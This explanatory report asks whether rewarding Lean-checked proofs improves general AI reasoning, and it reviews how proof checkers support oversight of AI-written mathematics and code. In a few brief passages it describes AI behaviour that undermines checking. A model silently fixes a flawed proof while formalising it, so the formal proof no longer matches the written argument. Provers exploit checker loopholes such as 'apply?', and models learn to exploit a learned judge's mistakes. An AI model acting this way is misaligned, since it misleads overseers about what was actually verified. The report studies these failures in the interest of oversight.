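If rewarding a model for proofs that Lean accepts also improves its ordinary-language mathematics, programming and other reasoning, better proof checkers could help produce more capable general-purpose models. If it doesn't, most of the capability gains are limited to formal mathematics and the small share of software that has a specification.

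### The experiment that would settle it

A team would take several copies of one general-purpose model, keep one as it is, and spend the same amount of computing on further training for each of the others:

| Further training | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Writing Lean proofs, with Lean's verdict as the reward | The effect in question |
| Imitating existing Lean proofs, with no reward | Whether a benefit comes from the verdict or just from exposure to formal text |
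| Solving the same problems in ordinary language, with known answers as the reward | Whether Lean adds anything to a reward that developers already have |

The team would then test every copy on informal mathematics, programming and reasoning in other subjects. It would also repeat each kind of training several times, because two runs with the same settings can end with different scores. The computing budget would have to include producing formal statements, which for AlphaProof took more computation than the main training.

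The comparison with the model trained on known answers matters most for judging spillover. If that model improves at programming as much as the one trained with Lean, developers could have had the same gain without a proof checker, and work on proof checkers would have added little to what was going to happen anyway.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Several studies come close, but each lacks at least one of the comparisons.

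### From one area of formal proof to another

The easiest kind of transfer to test is from one area of Lean to another. In *PhysProver*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 further training on physics. They used 2,933 lemmas from PhysLean, a Lean library for physics, and 2,608 new statements that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had proposed and existing provers had proved. Proofs earned a reward if Lean accepted them, unless they contained `apply?`, the command that had let incomplete V2 proofs pass.

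With 16 attempts per problem, the model's score on 250 held-out physics lemmas rose from 34.0% to 36.4%, a gain of six lemmas. Its score on miniF2F, which contains no physics, rose from 167 to 170 out of 244 problems. Within miniF2F, it solved two more algebra and two more number theory problems from MATH, a collection of school competition problems. Its score on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a harder contest, fell from 8 to 7 out of 15. The other categories didn't change.

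Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence that physics training improves formal mathematics in general. But the gain was only three problems, and they didn't compare the physics training with an equal amount of extra training on mathematics. The model may simply have become more consistent at writing Lean.

A more informative result from the same study compares two sets of training proofs, both of which Lean had accepted. The model's physics score fell from 34.0% to 27.6% when it was trained to imitate the PhysLean proofs and the other provers' proofs, but rose to 35.6% when it was trained on correct proofs it had written itself.

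Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *OptProver* when they adapted an olympiad prover, BFS-Prover-V2, to optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best value of a quantity. They translated textbooks on real and convex analysis into about 2,000 Lean theorems with proofs, which gave roughly 40,000 examples, each pairing a goal with the tactic that followed. Training on these examples made the prover worse at a new set of 400 optimisation problems. Removing the examples that the model predicted least well helped only slightly.

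Their explanation is that the model learned to write tactics in the style of the textbooks, which were valid but often didn't bring its own searches closer to a proof. One of their examples is an inequality about positive numbers uᵢ and vᵢ:

$$\sum_i \left(u_i \log\frac{u_i}{v_i} - u_i + v_i\right) \ge 0$$

A tempting tactic splits off the sum of the vᵢ, which is obviously positive, but the remaining part can be negative. With one term and u = v = 1, the whole expression equals 0 and the remaining part equals −1. Lean accepts the split, and the search then uses its budget on an unprovable goal.

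Li and colleagues fixed this by having the prover search for its own proofs of textbook theorems, Mathlib theorems and about 7,000 translated problems. They also trained it to prefer tactics that had led to a finished proof over those that had failed or led nowhere. The resulting model solved more than 55% of the optimisation problems, and they report that it stayed competitive on olympiad problems.

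So a prover can learn a new area of mathematics without forgetting the old one, but doing so took deliberate work even though the language, the checker and much of the library stayed the same. This is a reason not to assume that the skill carries over easily to tasks outside Lean.

### Using Lean to grade ordinary-language solutions

Two studies have used Lean to help train models that write solutions in ordinary language. In both, a separate system translates the work into Lean, so the model being trained never has to write a formal proof.

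In *Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation*, Leang, Hong and colleagues (2025) had two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o solve newly generated school-level problems. GPT-4o then translated each solution into Lean step by step, revising the translation up to five times if Lean couldn't run it. The researchers trained the model to imitate both solutions if Lean confirmed both, and to prefer the confirmed solution if Lean refuted the other. They discarded both solutions if Lean refuted both.

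They trained five small models on the resulting 3,508 examples and tested each on eight sets of problems. After this training, scores rose in 29 of the 40 cases, stayed the same in 8 and fell in 3. Llama-2-7B, an old and weak model, gained the most, rising from 39.4% to 59.4% on a set of simple arithmetic problems. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 82.4% to 83.8% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 44.0% to 46.0% on 500 problems from MATH.

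These gains don't isolate Lean's contribution, because the models were also learning from solutions by GPT-4o, a much stronger model. The study's own variants on GSM8K suggest that Lean's filtering helped in one way and not in another:

| Training given to Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
| Imitating all solutions | 82.2% |
| Imitating only those that Lean confirmed | 81.6% |
| Imitating confirmed solutions, then learning preferences from the pairs | 83.8% |

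Training the model to imitate only the confirmed solutions worked slightly worse than training it to imitate all of them, perhaps because there were fewer confirmed ones. The whole gain came from training on pairs of good and bad solutions, which requires some way to tell them apart. But the comparison didn't include pairs sorted by another method, such as a language model's judgment, so it doesn't show that Lean was necessary.

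Lean's verdicts were also less reliable here than in formal proving, because GPT-4o's translation can turn a wrong step into a true statement. When Leang and colleagues checked 54 cases by hand, they found that the Lean procedure had passed 5 faulty solutions. OpenAI's o1-mini, which judged solutions without Lean, had passed 12.

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) came closest to running the deciding experiment in *JURY-RL*. They trained three small models on 7,500 problems from MATH under several rewards and tested them on mathematics, code and general knowledge. For the Lean reward, the model writes eight solutions to a problem, and a separate system tries to prove in Lean that the most common answer is correct. If it succeeds, every solution with that answer earns 1 and the others earn 0.

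The averages below come from their published scores. "Maths" covers five benchmarks, and "other" covers two for code, one for following instructions and one for knowledge and reasoning across many subjects.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B, maths | Other | Llama-3.2-3B, maths | Other | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.2% | 19.8% | 27.6% | 28.5% | 29.7% | 29.1% |
| Known answers | 38.7% | 31.7% | 32.0% | 31.0% | 48.4% | 38.3% |
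| Most common answer | 34.9% | 29.8% | 31.4% | 30.3% | 43.1% | 39.3% |
| Language model as judge | 37.3% | 29.9% | 31.4% | 30.3% | 43.8% | 38.8% |
| Lean | 39.1% | 30.8% | 32.8% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 40.1% |

Training on mathematics with the Lean reward improved scores outside mathematics, but so did every other reward in the table. Lean did about as well as rewards based on known answers, scoring higher in three of the six columns and lower in the other three. The proof checker therefore gave developers no advantage on problems that already have answers. It would be more useful for problems whose answers nobody has written down, and there it did somewhat better than the alternatives.

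Even this advantage may not come from Lean. When the attempt to prove the most common answer fails, Chen and colleagues use a substitute reward that favours the more popular of the remaining answers. Suppose five of the eight solutions give the answer 12, two give 15 and one gives 9, and the system can't prove 12. The two solutions with 15 get about +0.11, the one with 9 gets about −0.20, and the five with 12 get roughly zero. This reward is meant to keep the model trying different answers, and it doesn't depend on whether 15 is correct.

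When the researchers replaced this substitute with a reward of zero, the models learned only from successful proofs, and for two of the three, the average score over all nine benchmarks fell below the average from training with the language-model judge. The researchers don't report a run that combines the judge with the same substitute, so readers can't tell from the table how much of Lean's lead over the judge comes from Lean.

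Another of their results suggests that chance plays a large part in the scores. One variant rewarded the model for the most common answer even when the proof failed. As they describe it, this is the same as simple majority voting, which ignores Lean and always rewards the most common answer, because solutions with that answer earn 1 either way. Yet the variant scored 4.4 points lower than majority voting for Qwen3-1.7B and 7.3 points lower for Qwen2.5-7B. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the harm of rewarding an unproved answer, but majority voting also rewards unproved answers. Unless the runs differed in some other way, the scores of two runs with the same reward can differ by more than the scores of the Lean and known-answer runs did.

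The gains in code may also have little to do with better reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B scored highest on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, when trained with a variant that rewarded a randomly chosen answer whenever the proof failed. That variant scored 22.0%, compared with 14.7% for the full Lean method. Models that start with very low scores can improve a lot just by learning to present an answer in the expected form.

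So the study shows that Lean can replace an answer key. It doesn't test whether learning to write formal proofs improves other reasoning, because none of the three models learned to write them.

### Formal and informal scores measure different things

If reasoning were a single skill, the models best at ordinary mathematics problems would also be the best at formal proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested 24 models on ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks in writing, checking and repairing proofs. Many of the tasks use a logical language small enough to explain in a short prompt, so a model doesn't need to know Lean or Mathlib and can't rely on remembered theorems.

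OpenAI's o4-mini had a reported score of 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, slightly ahead of its larger relative o3. On ProofGrid, it consistently came in the bottom half of the 24 models. On one proof-writing task it scored 6%, compared with 22% for o3. Other models that looked alike on ordinary problems also came apart:

| Model | 500 problems from MATH | A ProofGrid proof-writing task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
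| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |

Part of the difference arises because the MATH scores are all near the maximum, which hides differences in ability. But that can't explain why o4-mini beat o3 on one test and did much worse on the other. Strict notation doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either, because the proof checker tolerates small slips in form. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often made logical errors in proofs that they could recognise when shown the step in isolation.

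This is evidence against easy transfer from finding answers to writing proofs. It is much weaker evidence about transfer from formal proofs to other reasoning, and the finished models being compared differ in many ways besides their rewards. A more direct test would give these tasks to a prover trained on Lean and to the model it started from, since the notation would be new to both.

DeepSeek compared two of its models on 15 recent AIME problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 6 in Lean, while the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3 found the answers to 8. Ren and colleagues took the small difference as a sign that the gap between formal and informal reasoning was closing. The comparison doesn't measure that gap directly, however, because one model had to write proofs and the other had to find answers.

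DeepSeek-V3 had to find each AIME answer, which is always a whole number from 0 to 999. It wrote several solutions, and the most common answer counted as its response, whether or not the reasoning was sound. The prover had to prove a formal statement that already contained the correct number, and it succeeded if any one of its attempts passed.

Having the answer removes part of the work of a proof, sometimes most of it. But a proof also requires work that a contestant who only has to give an answer can skip. If a problem asks for the largest number with some property, a contestant might test small cases, notice a pattern and write down the right number. A proof also has to show that no larger number works. So 6 proofs could reflect more or less mathematical skill than 8 answers, depending on the problems. Jiang and colleagues argue more generally that formal and informal benchmarks test different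 things, and that a better score for final answers doesn't by itself demonstrate an ability to prove theorems.

### General-purpose models that improved without a proof checker

The record of general-purpose models can show how much developers achieved with other rewards, but not what Lean rewards would have added.

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and described the rewards it used in reinforcement learning for reasoning. A program compared the model's final answers to mathematics problems with the known answers and ran its code against tests. Another reward encouraged the model to present its reasoning and answer in the required format. The paper doesn't list a proof checker among the rewards. According to a later version, the mathematics problems excluded proofs because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct.

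This training raised the 2024 AIME score of R1-Zero, an early version that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, from 15.6% to 71.0%. R1 did not learn to reason from Lean's proof checking, though R1-Zero started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3, whose training text probably included some Lean, since V3 could write Lean proof sketches for DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

The results of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad support the same conclusion. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental general-purpose model had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Both models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. A year earlier, AlphaProof had needed formal statements and far more time.

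Without a proof checker, people had to read the 2025 proofs to judge whether they were correct. The olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's proofs, and former medallists graded OpenAI's.

Neither company published the full details of its training. Google DeepMind wrote that its reinforcement learning could use theorem-proving data, but it didn't say whether any of that data was formal. The olympiad results therefore show that a model can reach gold level without using Lean during the contest, but they don't show whether either company used Lean in training.

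Since then, general-purpose models have also solved much harder problems with definite answers. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, contains research-level problems. The best model solved about 5% of them when the tier was launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems, according to QbitAI's article *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). How that model was trained is not public either.

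### A learned judge for ordinary-language proofs

Reinforcement learning can't use known answers to reward proofs, because the problem often states the conclusion in advance. Lean can provide the reward by checking the proof, but only after somebody has translated the problem into Lean's formal language. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, DeepSeek instead trained a language model to judge proofs written in ordinary language.

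The developers began with about 17,500 contest problems that ask for proofs. Experts graded a sample of the proofs that a model had written for them, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound argument with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a proof with a fatal flaw. The judge learned to write a critique of a proof and then give its own grade. Its reward was higher the closer its grade was to the expert's:

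$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s_{\text{judge}} - s_{\text{expert}}|$$

This reward has a loophole because a judge can give a bad proof the correct grade of 0 while citing an error that isn't there. The developers therefore trained a second judge to check whether the errors cited in a critique were real, and multiplied the first judge's reward by the second judge's score.

The judge then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. This model also has to assess its own proof. When its output is in the right format, its reward is

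$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self}}$$

where R_proof is the judge's grade for the proof. R_self is high when the model's grade for its own proof matches the judge's and its critique is accurate. A perfect proof that the model correctly describes as perfect earns 1. A worthless proof that it describes as perfect earns 0, but a worthless proof that it accurately describes as worthless earns 0.24. The model therefore gains by admitting an error, and gains more by finding and fixing the error before it finishes.

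As the prover improves, it writes proofs that are harder to judge, so the judge also needs new training examples. The developers had the judge examine each new proof many times and used the second judge to check any errors the first reported. If the second judge confirmed enough critiques, the proof received the lowest grade they supported. If no critique found a genuine error, the proof received a 1. In the last rounds of training, this procedure replaced the human experts.

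DeepSeekMath-V2 reached gold level on the 2025 olympiad problems, again solving five of the six. With a large amount of computation, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, where the best human score was 90.

Other developers have since adopted the method. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes further training of Nemotron-3-Ultra, a general-purpose model from Nvidia, with a reward largely based on the one for DeepSeekMath-V2. The researchers selected 9,597 problems that the model solved in one, two or three of four attempts, as judged by another DeepSeek model. During training, Nemotron-3-Ultra's score rose quickly on 133 proof problems from recent contests. GPT-5.5 graded these proofs, so the evidence of improvement depends on how accurately it did so.

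Learned judges weaken the case that Lean rewards are necessary for progress in proof writing, but a model can still learn to exploit their mistakes during training. Having a second judge check a critique for false complaints helps with one kind of mistake, but not when both judges miss the same gap in a proof.

### Lean proofs in general-purpose training

At least one company has put Lean-checked proofs into the training of a general-purpose model and said so. Meituan's LongCat Team (2025), in *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking*, describes how the Chinese technology company produced them for a model with 560 billion parameters:

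1. A smaller model translated competition problems and their answers into Lean statements.
2. Lean removed translations with errors in syntax, and a language model removed those that seemed to have changed the meaning.
3. Existing provers solved some of the statements, and a language model wrote an ordinary-language explanation to go with each proof. These examples gave the LongCat model its first training as a prover.
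4. Expert iteration on the remaining statements added more proofs, each with its own explanation, and the team retrained the prover from scratch in every round.

The final collection became part of the fine-tuning data for the general-purpose model, alongside examples from science, programming, logic, general questions and tool use.

The LongCat Team used these proofs to improve theorem proving, which it described as a skill that most language models lacked. Another test in its report shows how the effect on other skills could be measured. Using a small model of the same design, the team varied the proportion of reasoning-heavy science and programming data in an earlier stage of training. A higher proportion raised scores by 27.7% on the 2024 AIME and 6.5% on LiveCodeBench, with one attempt per problem. Repeating the test with varying proportions of Lean proofs, and scoring the model on problems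 outside Lean, would supply much of the missing evidence on transfer.

Nvidia's training data also mixes formal and informal mathematics. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* drew its problems from Nemotron-Math-Proofs-v1, a collection that also contains Lean translations and Lean proofs. The later reinforcement learning rewarded proofs in ordinary language, but a model from the same developer may have been trained on the formal ones earlier. Even when a recipe is published, it can be hard to rule out that training on Lean contributed to a general-purpose model's reasoning.

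### Help from general-purpose models to provers

Transfer in the opposite direction, from general-purpose models and informal mathematics to formal proving, is much easier to document. GRPO came from DeepSeek's work on ordinary-language mathematics, DeepSeek-V3 planned proofs for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and Gemini translated AlphaProof's training problems.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 29,330 candidate statements for PhysProver, but only 8.9% were both well formed and provable. Zhang and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made many more syntax errors.

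General-purpose models can also do well in formal areas that nobody seems to have trained them for specifically. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 39.4% of the PhysProver lemmas about quantum field theory and GPT-5 solved 35.2%, compared with 26.8% for PhysProver itself after its physics training. PhysProver did better than both in the other three areas of physics. Zhang and colleagues think the larger models made better use of the definitions and lemmas supplied with each problem, which were longer in quantum field theory.

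This imbalance doesn't prove that formal training does little to improve general-purpose models. Researchers who build provers report how they used a general-purpose model, because it is part of their method. A company that improved a general-purpose model with a prover's output has less reason to publish that.

### What undisclosed training leaves unknown

Both the experiments and the record show that developers can produce strong general reasoning without rewarding formal proofs. DeepSeek trained R1 with rewards from known answers and unit tests, then used a learned judge to extend the approach to proofs in DeepSeekMath-V2. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, rewards from known answers worked about as well as rewards from Lean. Any improvement in general reasoning from Lean rewards should therefore be compared with the improvement from rewards that were already available and easier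 to produce.

The published experiments don't show that the spillover is zero. Formal proof could teach general habits, such as dealing with every case or noticing an unstated assumption, that training against known answers can't reward directly. The small models in these experiments may not be able to learn such habits. A large model that spent months proving theorems in Lean might learn them and use them elsewhere, but no published experiment has tested this at scale.

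The companies that train the largest models could test this, and some may already have. Developers routinely compare mixtures of training data on small models before a large run, as Meituan did with its science and programming data. If a company had tried adding Lean tasks, outsiders would not know whether its model also got better at programming.

This secrecy could bias the public evidence in either direction. If Lean rewards help general-purpose models, the companies that benefit have a commercial reason not to disclose it, and published studies will understate the spillover. Companies that tried Lean rewards and found no wider benefit would also have little reason to publish, so people would go on worrying about a spillover that is small. To find out, outsiders would need to know what share of a model's reinforcement learning used Lean and how a version trained without it performed on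 other tasks.

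## What proof checkers have so far done for oversight of AI work

Proof checkers have helped oversight most in mathematics. An expert usually has to read a research-level proof before anyone can rely on it, but the proof checker Lean can confirm a theorem before anyone has followed the argument. When an internal OpenAI model attempted ten research-level problems in February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In October the company published results on hundreds of problems at once, far more than experts could review quickly.

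### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The October release contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Many manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some results without them could contain errors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports, citing OpenAI's repository, that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof.

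In August, OpenAI published ten results, each with a formal proof (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, 2026). OpenAI's staff helped formalise the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness in the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. By October, there were far fewer formal proofs than results.

Errors emerged within a day. OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others over a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction in the two that depended on it. OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae credits outside experts. A faithful formal version of the argument should have exposed the wrong sign before publication. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have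 announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

The formal proofs also don't necessarily cover the results that specialists care about. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a Lean proof.

### Who has read the formal statements

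A Lean proof lets people skip reading the argument only if somebody has read the formal statement. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. Xie (2026) reports in *What the Machine Invented* that the repository's catalogue of formal proofs marked their review status as "unchecked".

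Xie used AI to read the manuscripts in 38 of the most prominent families and labelled 19 of those families as having a formal proof of the main result. These include the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, and a new bound on the number of operations needed to multiply matrices. The 19 families without that label include a special case of the Hodge conjecture and a proof that no algorithm can decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Xie didn't compile any of the Lean code, so the labels describe what the code appears to contain.

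In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compiled 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects to measure the structure of the proofs. This independently ran the software on a substantial part of the release, but it doesn't test whether the statements are the right ones.

Buzzard's blog, the Xena Project, reported a more serious gap on 12 November, in a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with accompanying Lean code, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that has been open since 1960, with no restrictions, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. According to the blog, OpenAI never claimed otherwise and may have published before some of the formalisations were complete.

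So about 13% of the theorems that seemed to have a Lean proof had no Lean proof of their main claim. This failure differs from the mistranslations described earlier and is easier to detect, because a reader only has to compare two theorems and see that one is missing.

The results without formal proofs still depend on experts, and some experts can't follow them. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, reports that nobody had finished checking OpenAI's proof of the Hodge case by late November, when a number theorist said he didn't know whether anyone understood it. OpenAI has also announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. It is keeping the proof private while a committee of five physicists considers it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

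### A checked theorem can accompany an unchecked paper

In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI says its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the Lean code with the written paper in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that the two contain different arguments.

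In one small example, they gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas the polynomial equals 1. When they asked the model to turn this argument into Lean, it silently corrected the factors to (x − 1)²(x + 1) and produced a valid proof. Lean's acceptance therefore established the theorem but would have misled anyone who took it as a check on the written argument.

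In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma bounds the size of a function N⁻¹F in terms of a function F. The paper and the closest Lean theorem give these bounds:

$$\text{Paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

The superscript is the number of derivatives that each measure of size includes. The Lean version needs control of one more derivative of F, so its result is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper bounds the effect of pressure using one quantity, while the Lean code uses a second quantity as well and reaches its bound by a different argument.

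Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times. The weaker bound was evidently enough for the formal proof. But mathematicians will learn the method from the paper, and those who want to reuse its stronger lemma can't rely on the Lean proof to verify it.

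Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem, which no program can solve in general. Their result concerns any ambiguity that could arise in mathematical text, however contrived. It rules out a program that always translates correctly, but is little help in estimating how often a good translator fails on real papers.

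### Help with reading the statements

*Paper2Lean* (2026) reports how often its system's translations into Lean matched the original research papers. The system translated 20 papers and proved every result it had translated. Four experts in mathematical optimisation then compared the formal statements with the papers and judged 473 of 494 items (95.7%) faithful. AlphaProof's translator had achieved 60% on olympiad problems, but that was a different task.

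Lean accepted complete proofs for all 21 unfaithful items. These items came from seven papers, so about a third of the papers contained at least one wrong statement.

People also make mistakes when they formalise theorems. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems from a leading journal that people formalised and reviewed by hand. The dataset's developers then asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for mistakes, and confirmed the findings themselves. The models found errors in 11 of the 50 formal statements. In seven other cases, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

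This is direct evidence that AI can improve the step that Lean leaves to people. The audit doesn't show how many errors the models missed, though the developers report that nobody has found another error since the release.

Other tools reduce how much a person has to read. A theorem may depend on hundreds of definitions and lemmas, but a person doesn't need to read lemmas that Lean has checked, and many definitions come from libraries that people already trust. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) cites the main theorem of a project on Brownian motion, a mathematical model of random movement. The theorem depends on 227 items, and a tool called Lean Compass selected 14 of them for a person to review.

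*PaperFormalizer* puts each hypothesis of a Lean theorem next to the assumption it came from and marks any hypothesis that the paper left implicit. An author can then confirm the statement without reading the formal proof. When its developers tried it on one of their own papers, about neural causal models, the system proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired, neither of them a main result (*PaperFormalizer*, 2026). Finding false claims in its developers' own paper is a clear gain for oversight, and the same check applies equally to papers written by AI.

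### Software with a proof

Unlike unit tests, a proof can cover every input to an AI-written program, provided somebody has written a specification. For a routine that sorts lists of whole numbers, the specification is short:

```lean
def Sorts (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (f xs).Perm xs
```

The first condition requires the output to be in increasing order, and the second requires it to contain exactly the items of the input. Without the second condition, a program that always returned an empty list would pass. Together, the conditions determine the correct output for every list. They don't limit running time, so a program proved to satisfy `Sorts` could still be too slow to use.

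Three benchmarks from 2025 tested whether language models could produce verified code. One of them, *VERINA*, by Ye, Yan and colleagues, set 189 programming tasks in Lean and scored the code, specification and proof separately. With one attempt at each, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks and a sound and complete specification for 51.0%, but completed only 3.6% of the proofs.

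In *CLEVER*, Thakur, Lee and colleagues tested whether a model could write a specification, prove it equivalent to a hidden one written by a person, and then write a program and prove that it met the specification. The best systems completed every step for one of 161 problems.

*A benchmark for vericoding*, by Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, supplied the specification, so the model only had to write the program and the proof. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages. General-purpose models succeeded on 27% of the problems in Lean, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the programming language Rust) and 82% in Dafny, a language in which an automatic solver does much of the proving. The problems differ between the three sets, so the success rates don't isolate the effect of the language.

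These scores are now mostly out of date. Models have since gone from solving a small fraction of PutnamBench to solving all of it, and their proofs about programs have probably improved too. Better proving would help less with the other weakness in the *VERINA* results: o4-mini got the specification wrong about half the time. A wrong specification is also harder for the user to notice than a missing proof.

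### Judges trained on formal labels

Proof checkers can also help indirectly, by helping to train a model that judges reasoning the checkers can't verify. Such a model learns from examples in which each step is labeled correct or incorrect, usually by a person or a stronger model.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Step-Level Reasoning Verifiers with Formal Verification Tools*, used a method called FoVer to produce the labels mechanically. Language models wrote solutions to problems in formal logic and theorem proving, and two programs, the solver Z3 and the proof assistant Isabelle, marked each step. The researchers trained judges on these labels and tested them on ordinary reasoning. The judges had to find errors in written solutions in one test and, in the other, choose the best of several answers to questions from 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, logic and general knowledge.

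The trained judges did better than the same models without the training, and they matched or beat judges trained on labels from people or stronger models. In this case, training on formal material improved performance on informal material, although the skill was judging rather than solving.

These learned judges can still be wrong, and neither Z3 nor Isabelle will catch their mistakes. The method makes good labels easier to produce, but it doesn't extend formal certainty to claims in ordinary language. A judge that picks the best of several answers makes the system that wrote them more useful, so the result is also a gain in capability.

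### Proofs that readers can explore

Lean can show people that a theorem is true even when they have no idea why. Even specialists were in that position with some of the October manuscripts. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

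The Lean code is often no easier to read. People divide a long proof into intermediate claims, which shorten it when several later steps use the same claim. Aryal found that 40% of OpenAI's formal proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% of proofs in Mathlib. The comparison doesn't control for subject matter.

In *Explorable Proofs*, Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026) used Lean to make written proofs easier to understand. One of their examples is the theorem that x² − 1 is never prime when x is a whole number greater than 2. The reader chooses x with a slider, and each line of the proof shows the resulting values. At x = 2 the expression equals 3, which is prime, and the page marks the steps of the proof that fail. The reader can see that the theorem needs x > 2 because one factor of (x − 1)(x + 1) is 1 when x is 2.

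The system builds such a page in four stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 writes a Lean proof that follows the order of the written one, with a named claim for each step.
2. GPT-5.1 links the Lean claims to the sentences they correspond to.
3. The system compares Lean's hypotheses and goals before and after each tactic to find out which steps depend on which.
4. Lean evaluates the proof on the reader's numbers, and the results appear in the text.

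A chatbot can also work through an example, but it may get the numbers wrong. Here they come from running the Lean proof.

In a study with 16 participants, those who had the explorable version gave more correct and more detailed answers to questions about the proofs than those who had the written proof and a chatbot. An instructor also preferred the first group's descriptions of how the proofs worked. This is encouraging because an earlier attempt to annotate proofs on video, which Kambhamettu and colleagues cite, was popular with students but produced no measured improvement in comprehension.

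The study is small, and the prototype handles only simple algebraic proofs from an introductory university course. The readers in the study are learning proofs that experts already understand. For oversight, the system would have to help experts with a proof that nobody understands. That proof may run to hundreds of pages and have no numerical examples to try.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

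All these uses depend on someone having stated the question in formal terms, or on training material where that was possible. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending formal guarantees to AI systems that act in the world. Their design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate, which people can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on risk instead of a certainty:

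$$P_W(\text{the outcome violates } S) \le \varepsilon$$

W is the world model, S is the specification, and ε is the largest risk that people are willing to accept.

A sorting routine fits this design easily. Its world is the programming language, whose rules people wrote down exactly. Its specification is the two conditions above, and Lean's kernel is the verifier.

Suppose a scientist asks an AI research assistant which of two drugs to study next. A proof checker could confirm that the assistant's program computes the intended statistic, but not that the patients in the data resemble those the drug is meant for, or that the assistant has weighed the side effects sensibly. Nobody has a formal definition of good advice on this question, and two competent scientists might disagree about what to recommend.

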